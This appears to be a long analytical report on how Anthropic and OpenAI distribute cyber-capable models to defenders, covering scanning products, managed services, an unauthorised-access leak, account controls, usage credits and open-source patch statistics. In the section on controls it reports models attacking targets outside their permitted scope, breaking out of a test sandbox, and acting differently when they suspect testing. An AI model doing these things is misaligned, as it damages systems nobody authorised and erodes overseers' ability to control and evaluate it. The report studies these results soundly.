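Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, gives customers the results of a model's search for flaws without letting them instruct the model, so they can't tell it to write an exploit. Since August, it has used a Mythos model to search code chosen by customers on Enterprise plans. It lists each flaw with a standard category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Customers get Mythos only for the scan, so if they want help applying a fix, they use the models they already had access to.

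Claude Security lets Anthropic serve companies that it hasn't vetted for direct access. In November, Anthropic moved the product's scans to Mythos 5.2, still without requiring customers to join the Cyber Verification Program. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Claude Security customers therefore get a somewhat better search than they would from unrestricted access to Opus 5.5.

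Anthropic also wants other companies to build Mythos into the security tools that hospitals and utilities already use. The model would run a fixed task in the background, and users would see only its output, such as a list of proposed patches. Anthropic announced this in August, but under its October rules it was taking only expressions of interest and not yet reviewing applications. OpenAI already let companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

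Giving customers a list of flaws is safer than giving them the model, but still dangerous. Someone who has stolen a company's code could use the list to find where to attack, and the suggested fixes, like any patch, give further clues. The method therefore depends on customers scanning only code they own, which Anthropic requires. This rule is hardest to enforce for open-source software, because anyone can copy it and many companies have a legitimate reason to scan it.

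The customer also can't ask Mythos questions. A security team that doubts a finding has to test the flaw by hand or with a weaker model, instead of having Mythos demonstrate it. A large company can do that, but a small one may just trust the severity rating or ignore the list.

### Security firms as intermediaries

In a managed service, a skilled person uses the model on the client's behalf, and the client never gets access to it. On 10 August OpenAI expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, in which approved firms use its cyber models on their clients' systems. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* lists 16 of these firms, including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security companies CrowdStrike and Sophos. Depending on the job, the firm uses the Blue or Red model to look for flaws, stage a mock attack or clean up after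 a real one.

Giving access to security firms could help clients such as a rural hospital, which can't pass a review for advanced access and wouldn't have anyone to use the model if it did. A firm that already monitors the hospital's computers knows which machines matter and when it can restart them, and it can also check settings and passwords. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to the 2025 researchers' advice to reach weak but important organisations through suppliers.

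In October, Anthropic also opened applications for managed services, in which a firm uses the model on behalf of clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and only on code or systems that the client owns or runs. The client receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. The firm must apply separately for each service, make security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on the application. Until Anthropic approves the service, the firm can use the model only on its own systems.

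OpenAI's protections for clients vary more from one engagement to another. They can include identity checks, logs, human oversight and written limits on what the firm may test. A client who knows little about security is poorly equipped to negotiate them. Clients also have to pay the firm, and many of the organisations that most need the service would struggle to afford it.

The method also concentrates risk. A firm with 500 clients holds an account on a powerful model, access to each client's network and a list of that network's vulnerabilities. Anyone who broke into the firm would have what they needed to attack its clients.

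### The leak of April 2026

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it and Glasswing began, partly because one of them was a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating reported access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems.

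The group apparently did no harm. It had used the model regularly for two weeks by the time the news broke, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). But attackers with the same access could have used Mythos Preview for those two weeks, when no open-weight model came close to it.

Anthropic chose its partners with great care, but a leak still happened through a contractor. When a developer vets an organisation, it doesn't also vet the outside staff who work on that organisation's systems, or the staff of the developer's own suppliers. Having few partners makes leaks less likely but can't rule them out. Managed services and partner products involve more people, so the developer needs ways to limit the damage when one of them causes a leak.

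### Controls on approved users

The simplest controls make an account hard to steal or share. Since 1 September OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that works only with the genuine website, so a password stolen through a fake page isn't enough to get in. Anthropic has given users of Defense Access, its lowest tier, until 15 December to adopt a login that resists this kind of phishing.

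By the same date, these users must stop using API keys, the strings of characters that let a program call a model without anyone logging in. Programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code by accident, and whoever finds one can use the account. Until the deadline, Anthropic makes the keys expire after seven days. It recommends switching to a system in which a program proves its identity each time and receives a short-lived pass.

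None of this would stop a contractor with a legitimate login from helping friends. To stop that, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, which means keeping some of their data. Users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it finds misuse.

Many security teams reasonably dislike this rule because their conversations with the model describe unfixed flaws, and a large store of such conversations would be valuable to spies. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with no data retention. The exemption may suit these organisations, but it leaves Anthropic with very little to examine if something goes wrong.

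Other controls protect against mistakes by the model itself. When a model refuses less, it can do real damage by straying from its assigned target, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to specify which systems the model may touch, to keep it away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to have software review risky actions before the model takes them. Most of these measures are recommended but not required for access.

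OpenAI has also trained its newer models to respect those limits. In tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something outside the permitted scope about once in 18 attempts, and GPT-6 Cyber about once in 1,400. When OpenAI added the instructions it uses in practice, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits every time. Its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so it should do well on similar tests but could do worse on unfamiliar systems.

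Anthropic made comparable progress. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, the newer model was also more likely than earlier ones to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

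### The pause of November 2026

Five months after declaring its filters good enough to release Fable 5, Anthropic decided that its next models needed better ones. In an essay of 30 November, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

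The pause doesn't affect models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 remain available. Amodei did not name the models he was holding back or say when they would come out. In the same essay, he separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training a later model.

The decision is compatible with Anthropic's having recently vouched for the safeguards in Fable 5.2, because a filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 does more harm when the model behind it is more capable. If models improve faster than filters do, a developer that relies on filters will eventually have to stop releasing its best models to the public, or accept more risk. It can still offer them to verified users, or through products and managed services, because those methods don't depend on filters alone.

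Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delays and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough to end them. It also points out that the essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the products meant to sell that quarter had come out on schedule. Most of this criticism concerns the training delay, but it also applies to the pause on releases, because Anthropic sets the standard for its classifiers and judges whether they meet it.

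Amodei wrote in October that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead over its rivals. That makes it less likely that the current pause is purely for show, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to end it early. Anthropic has recently given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models much like an employee's. It could let them test the classifiers and publish the results before it resumes general release.

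## What do usage credits pay for?

An organisation that passes the vetting still has to pay to run the model, and searching a large program can cost millions of dollars. Usage credits cover this cost. The holder runs the model as a paying customer would, and the developer deducts the list price of each use from the credit balance until it reaches zero.

### Why a search uses so many tokens

Reading the code once is fairly cheap. Mythos Preview could read the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines for about $10,000, assuming ten tokens a line. But a single reading rarely reveals a subtle flaw.

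*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff searched for software flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and repeated these steps as needed. Finally, another copy checked the reports and threw out flaws that were real but trivial.

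A model normally has to process the whole conversation again at each step, so a file it read at the start counts as input many times. (Developers usually charge less for repeated text, but the sums below ignore this discount.) Many runs also find nothing important. Carlini and colleagues ran their search about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

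### What $100 million buys

Anthropic meant its commitment of up to $100 million to cover "substantial usage" of Mythos Preview during the research preview. How much that buys at the list price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens depends on the mix of the two. If 90% of the tokens are input:

0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $125 = $35 per million tokens

$100 million ÷ $35 per million tokens ≈ 2.9 trillion tokens

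Output is a tenth of the tokens but more than a third of the cost, so the number of tokens the credits buy is sensitive to the mix of input and output. If 80% of the tokens are input, the average price rises to $45 and the credits buy 2.2 trillion tokens.

If the credits were split equally among the roughly 50 organisations that had access in April, each would get $2 million, or about 57 billion tokens. The equal split is an assumption, like the 90%, because Anthropic did not say how it would divide them. Each share would pay for 100 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD.

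A big company can use up that much quickly. In June, The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, reported that Palo Alto Networks had "very quickly" used more than $1 million worth of tokens searching its own code. Another tester said that even a couple of weeks could cost millions. If all 50 organisations had used $1 million every three weeks, the credits would have run out in six weeks.

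Most participants probably used much less, but there is no official total to confirm this. Anthropic's May progress report gave the number of flaws participants had found but not the amount of credits they had spent. Anthropic also didn't mention new credits when it added about 150 organisations in June. If the original $100 million had to cover all 200 organisations, an equal share would be $500,000.

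### OpenAI's $10 million

OpenAI's first commitment, made in February, was a tenth the size. The company promised $10 million in API credits, which pay for programs to call its models directly. It sought a different kind of recipient, inviting applications from teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients in April. Socket and Semgrep make tools that check the software components other companies build on, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human experts to find vulnerabilities.

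These firms can spread the benefit of a credit widely. Socket runs OpenAI's models in its system for checking newly published open-source packages for malicious code, according to its *OpenAI cybersecurity grant program*. One check of a package can protect everyone who would have installed it. The firms also sell security products, so the credits lower their business costs as well as helping the public.

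The credits came through OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, which began as a $1 million fund awarded in units of $10,000, as credits, direct funding or an equivalent. The February update, reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, shifted the programme towards large-scale use of OpenAI's own models, and the new $10 million was all in credits.

### What it costs to find a flaw

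The published figures for finding a flaw differ enormously, partly because they count different things:

| Search | Cost in tokens | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Carlini and colleagues |
| FFmpeg, several hundred runs | About $10,000 | The 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones | Carlini and colleagues |
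| Palo Alto Networks' own code, about three weeks | More than $1 million | More than two dozen critical flaws | Parekh, quoting The Information |

If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding in OpenBSD cost up to $500. Palo Alto Networks spent around $40,000 for each critical flaw. This figure is much higher partly because the whole cost is divided among only the most serious flaws, and the company probably found lesser ones too. The company found critical flaws about five times as fast as its existing tools normally would.

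None of these figures includes the cost of checking the results. That cost is small for memory-safety flaws, and Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg. Other kinds of flaw need more human judgement. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the findings from several models at Palo Alto Networks were false positives, although the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Mythos found one low-severity bug in the open-source project Curl and raised several false alarms.

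Skilled people's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn’t matter for us* describes a research session that used about $200 in tokens and one to two days of a professional's time. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that time cost five to ten times as much as the tokens. Hacktron sells security services that rely on such people, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but Anthropic also hired outside experts to check its model's reports.

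### Credits or cash?

Credits are cheaper to give than cash, because $1 million in credits normally costs the developer less than $1 million to provide. How much less is not public, though The Information reported that Mythos was extremely costly to run. But opub's *Mythos found the bugs. Who pays for the fixes?* gives the June price of Mythos 5, a somewhat better model, as $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below that of Mythos Preview. Either the new model was much cheaper to run or the April price of Mythos Preview had included a generous margin. The developer saves less if it is short of computers, because it then has to turn away paying work to serve the recipients.

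Even at full list price, the $100 million was a small sum for Anthropic. Willison (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the company's July revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion, so $100 million is a little over half a day's revenue.

A donor also knows roughly what credits will pay for, since the recipient can only use them to run the model. That is an advantage if the recipient mainly needs to run the model, but by May this often wasn't the case. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's description of the imbalance that poor AI-generated reports used to cause, in which anyone could cheaply ask a model for a "problem" but maintainers needed a lot of time and money to respond. The reports have become much better,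 but somebody still has to read them, and credits that pay for a model to draft a patch can't pay a volunteer to take a week off work to review it.

Funders can also tie cash to a task. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* (2024) describes a programme that gives each project $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a security training course and $2,000 at each of two later check-ins. The projects also get cloud computing credits. This mix pays people for their time while giving the funder some control over how they use it.

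The amounts needed can be small. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, spent $1.25 million in one year on more than 60 security audits, or about $20,000 each. Carlini and colleagues spent about $20,000 on tokens to search OpenBSD for flaws. A project that already has a long list of unfixed flaws would probably benefit more from $20,000 in wages than from another search. Yet Anthropic's August fund, the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, consists of credits, as did most of its April package.

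### Expiry and dependence on one supplier

Credits often come with a deadline. The *Claude API Credit Award* from the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute offers researchers up to $100,000 in Claude tokens, which they must spend within 12 months. Anthropic's free subscriptions for maintainers, which aren't strictly credits, also expire. Under the *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, up to 10,000 people can get the Claude Ultra plan free for six months. The subscription has no cash value, the recipient can't transfer it, and it doesn't renew automatically, though people may apply again. Anthropic may charge for use beyond the plan's limits and can end the programme at any time.

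A deadline encourages people to start searching for vulnerabilities early, which is useful while defenders have a head start. It can also encourage them to find vulnerabilities faster than they can fix them.

Credits tie the user to one developer's models, and sometimes to one way of buying them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Startups*, startups that receive credits from Anthropic can use them only on its own service, not through Amazon's cloud. Glasswing participants could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as Anthropic, but the model was still Anthropic's.

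A team becomes more dependent on one model as it writes instructions and builds tools for it, because switching would mean testing them all again. Palo Alto Networks avoided much of this dependence by working with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A volunteer project that relies on donated credits will mostly use whichever model the donor sells, even if another would suit it better.

### Did the launch partners need a subsidy?

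Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could have paid for their own tokens. Palo Alto Networks paid nothing for its tests because Anthropic subsidised them. But The Information found corporate security executives preparing to raise their budgets for such models, since a major breach can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Zscaler, another security company, said Mythos was much more expensive than existing code-scanning tools but still worth the money, according to Digital Today.

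Subsidising even a rich company can make sense. In April nobody outside Anthropic knew how much the model would find, and a security team might have needed months to get several million dollars approved for an experiment, which would have used up much of the head start. Participants also searched open-source code that others rely on, and a company has little incentive to pay for everyone else's safety. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes argues in Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* that cost limits attackers too. Free tokens therefore give defenders an advantage over attackers, who have to pay for theirs.

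These reasons justify a short free trial better than a long subsidy. Once Palo Alto Networks had found two dozen critical flaws in three weeks, it knew what the model was worth. The credits also worked as marketing, because companies that saw such results began planning to pay. A better plan would have limited the credits large companies could spend on their own products and saved the rest for open-source code and organisations that couldn't afford the model.

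Anthropic has since aimed some credits at poorer users. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a separate program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, where smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. If each received the full amount, the $15 million would cover 150 governments. The credits work only with Anthropic's public models, but the governments also get weekly training and technical support, which may help a town without a security team more than the credits do.

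### When the credits run out

A company that kept spending $1 million every three weeks would pay about $17 million a year. Few organisations need to search that much code, and even large companies have looked for savings. Palo Alto Networks now uses Mythos to plan how to break into a program and a cheaper model, Opus 4.7, to carry out the plan. The software company UiPath found that its instructions used about 150,000 tokens before each investigation began, or $3.75 at Mythos Preview's input price.

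Small users could rely on cheaper models for more of the work. Compare the Cloud reports that eight such models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. It says Mythos Preview costs more than 1,000 times as much as that model, but this is true only of output tokens. At the $35 average, the ratio is about 320. However, the models in that test, which AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes, were repeating a published find, and a search without such a lead takes far more tokens on any model. Hacktron estimates that running a separate copy of a large model on each file would cost thousands of dollars even for a fairly small program.

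Falling prices help more. In November, according to Willison, Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which averages $11.20 per million if 90% of the tokens are input. At that price, a search that used as many tokens as the one on OpenBSD would cost at most $6,400. A town or a small company could afford that, as long as the filters don't interrupt the work, but it is still a lot for an unpaid maintainer.

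Each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, so a project has to search its old code again instead of checking only the changes. One grant of credits is therefore not enough, even if it is generous. Organisations that can pay will repeat the search whenever a better model comes out, while a volunteer project has to wait for another donation.

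## How do grants to open-source security organisations fit in?

A free search gives a volunteer project a list of flaws but no extra people to fix them. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have therefore also given money to foundations that help open-source projects with security. The need is large, since by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to such projects and knew of patches for only 629.

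### Why open source needs separate help

A company can have its own engineers fix a flaw in its code. But thousands of companies may depend on an open-source component that none of them owns, so whoever finds a flaw in it has to report it to the maintainer and wait for a fix.

Anthropic reported in May that companies using Claude Security, mostly on their own code, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic had also spent months searching open-source projects with the stronger Mythos Preview, but Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported. The comparison makes the companies look better because Anthropic did not say how many flaws they left unpatched.

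Many maintainers were already struggling. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed him, according to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026). AI-generated reports have since improved. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But a correct report makes more work than a wrong one, because after checking it, the maintainer also has to write, test and release a patch.

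The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires organisations that act as stewards of open-source projects to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, though they face no penalties if they fail to. These reporting duties began on 11 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

### Where the cash went

On 17 March, three weeks before Project Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants to two bodies within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS says its share was $2.5 million.

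Anthropic announced its $4 million in April. According to daily.dev, $2.5 million was for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic was also a March donor, so the two announcements may partly cover the same money.

Alpha-Omega makes grants to projects and foundations, pays for security audits, and places security experts in open-source communities. Its past grants helped the Rust Foundation introduce a safer way for programmers to publish packages, and paid for fixes to critical flaws in Node.js and in PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. OpenSSF develops shared tools and standards and helps maintainers sort incoming reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, valued that help more than the money. He welcomed the March grants but warned that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". The Apache Software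 Foundation is a non-profit that hosts hundreds of projects, including one of the most widely used web servers.

It is hard to trace what the donations have paid for. Alpha-Omega planned to spend the March money on tools, automation and training to help projects keep pace with AI-generated reports. In May it partnered with Anthropic to help maintainers process and triage those reports, and in June it provided the first funding for Akrites, a joint effort described below. There seems to be no public breakdown of Anthropic's $2.5 million or account of how Apache has used its $1.5 million, so outsiders can't tell how much has reached maintainers as pay.

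### The Defender Advantage Fund

The Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced on 21 August, is worth $35 million, almost nine times the cash donation, but all of it is in credits. It supports organisations that help maintainers. Anthropic says recipients can use the grants to patch known flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in a way that other projects can copy, or redesign software so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

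Redesign would do the most good in the long run. Rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors, for example, removes thousands of possible flaws that nobody would have to find, report or patch. But The Next Web's objection to the fund, "Credits are not maintainers", also applies most to redesign, because maintainers have to agree to the new design and look after it for years.

Anthropic wanted to start with a few large pilot grants and promised to name the first recipients within weeks. It doesn't appear to have named any by early December.

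The best-documented use of the fund is finding more flaws. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, searches open-source projects for free and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that the fund covers the cost and that 116 applications had arrived by the time of the launch coverage. Projects have to apply, and Anthropic favours established ones that many others rely on. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects with the longest backlogs from this part of the fund.

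### OpenAI, GitHub and smaller donors

OpenAI contributed to the March grants, and some of its $10 million in credits went to companies that check open-source code. It also runs Patch the Planet, in which experts use its models to help maintainers confirm flaws and get fixes into their projects. The programme supplies people as well as a model, which is closer to what overworked maintainers need than another scan.

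GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects cash and trains their maintainers. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) covers 67 projects that AI software depends on, and lists backers from outside the security industry, such as American Express, Shopify and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. At the fund's usual $10,000 per project, those grants would total $670,000.

The security company depthfirst has offered open-source projects up to $5 million, again in credits. To advertise its scanner, it searched the video software FFmpeg, where Mythos Preview had already found a 16-year-old flaw, and found 12 more vulnerabilities for about $1,000. The low price is encouraging, but the search also gave FFmpeg's maintainers 12 more reports to handle.

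### Akrites and Gold Eagle

If several companies scan the same popular project with similar models, they will find many of the same flaws. Each may then send its own report, and perhaps a patch that conflicts with another's. Two joint efforts are meant to prevent this.

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the bank Citi. Members contribute engineers, expertise or money to a shared response team, which is meant to give maintainers one partner instead of many unconnected vulnerability reporters. The team works in confidence and returns fixes to the original project on the maintainer's terms. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will fix the latest version itself. Anyone running an older version would still have to upgrade to get the fix.

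Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard and a founding member, described the problem as maintainers "who are already overwhelmed, unreachable, or haven't touched a project in years". Grants to individual maintainers can't help projects that have no maintainer, so this part of Akrites fills a gap.

Some security specialists doubted that another organisation would help. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Albert Veli wrote that Akrites sounded similar to the existing private list on which Linux distributors coordinate fixes, and that a parallel process could fragment the community. Another participant disputed the comparison. Fragmentation is still a risk, because a reporter who doesn't know which channel to use may use several and send the maintainer duplicate reports.

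Gold Eagle is the American government's version. President Trump created it by executive order on 2 June, and in July the White House (2026) described it as a clearinghouse that receives vulnerability reports, prioritises them and reduces duplicate scanning. The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it with industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the programme will focus on open-source software, and anyone can report a flaw through its platform, VINCE, which the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University.

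Gold Eagle relies on existing government powers and resources, so it brings better sorting but no announced new money for maintainers. Both efforts also gather information about unpatched flaws in one place, which would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service that gained access to it.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software. They exclude what Glasswing partners find in their own products. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November gives these figures:

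| Stage | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the models produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Candidates that the firms judged to be real flaws |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Flaws sent to maintainers after an outside check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Flaws sent to maintainers without an outside check |
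| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

The number of candidate flaws drops most before any maintainer is involved. The outside firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. About 28,000 had neither been reviewed nor reached a maintainer.

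The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they checked, which shows that the model rarely invents a flaw. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws already reported by others and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. The figure therefore overstates how many findings are new and worth a patch. It also may not hold for the other 83% of candidates, since Anthropic sends those it considers most serious for review first.

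Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Most reports skipped the outside check, largely because maintainers asked for everything the model had found and did not want to wait. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 such reports on request. The November total is 3,225, mainly because Anthropic had found that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting them. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

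Most of the direct reports have concerned less serious flaws. Of the 1,129 that Anthropic had sent by May, the model rated only 175 as high or critical. This partly explains why so few reports lead to a patch, since maintainers were rightly fixing the dangerous flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

By November, maintainers had patched 12.4% of all reported flaws, up from 6.1% in May. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or replying to the report, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by searching the project's code with Claude. Many reports were also recent, so their 90 days had not run out. A patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

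### 217 fixes or 629?

A much lower number appeared in the press a week later. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this "a staggering failure". He noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

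Garrity took his count from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives the full breakdown:

217 fixed + 4,866 reported + 193 not yet reported + 1,654 duplicates + 419 withdrawn = 7,349 entries

The fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087. The two sources therefore cover the same reports and differ only in how many are marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, treats the 217 as part of the 629. If so, maintainers have also patched 412 of the flaws that the ledger still lists as reported.

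Anthropic keeps a finding's details secret until its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch, and may not mark its ledger entry as fixed until then. That would explain part of the gap, but the windows for summer patches should have closed by November, and the ledger gained only 15 fixes in eight weeks. Anthropic probably also updates the ledger slowly. In June, VulnCheck found that the ledger had stayed at 27 fixes for nearly three weeks, while Anthropic was already reporting 88 advisories.

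Garrity's own research suggests that 217 is too low. He found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public vulnerability catalogue, and an entry usually appears only once a fix exists. The dashboard's 629 is the better figure for patches, though it still leaves more than 4,400 reports without a known fix.

Garrity also argues that the flaws matter little, since attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. But the number could equally be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which would be a success. His criticism of the duplicates is much stronger. He had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to report them first, and the number Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and has some interest in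 a dramatic headline.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic released too little detail to show why. The dashboard has since addressed part of this complaint. It would address more if it showed how long each report had been waiting, because a vulnerability reported in May and still unpatched is more concerning than one reported last week.

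### What maintainers ask for

Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, since a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average to fix. Others, as the direct reports show, wanted everything at once. A project with paid engineers may prefer to sort the reports itself, while the same reports could take up a volunteer's free evenings for months.

Experiences of the reports differ just as much. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even in raw form. A working exploit helped most because it lets an engineer verify the flaw "right away", he said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

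Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, had a worse experience with the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because handling each one privately takes too much work. Stenberg evidently thinks avoiding that work is worth the risk that attackers will read the reports too.

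Anthropic's own test of OSS Scanner had gone far better. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and rejected only one, though another 11 were duplicates. The results can differ so much partly because a tester confirms that the code misbehaves, while a maintainer like Stenberg also asks whether an attacker could ever supply the input that causes it. People have also searched curl so thoroughly that it has few serious flaws left to find.

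Severity ratings show the same difference. The outside firms gave a flaw exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases. But according to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is rated high or critical, the rating doesn't help a maintainer decide which flaw to fix first.

OSS Scanner deals with some of these complaints. Maintainers can tell it which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. These features don't give projects more people, however. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, welcomed Akrites because it promised maintainers money and full-time help.

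KIberblick's publisher also runs a small AI scanning service. It checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it, and says projects have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. With only 15 projects, it could choose ones that respond well, so the figure is weak evidence of what Anthropic could achieve. The figure is still consistent with what Arapov said about reports that an engineer can verify at once.

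### Which stage does each kind of support relieve?

| Support | What it provides | Stage it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Cash for audits, experts, tools and training | Checking and fixing |
| Apache Software Foundation | Cash, use not publicly known | Unclear |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Credits | Finding flaws and drafting patches |
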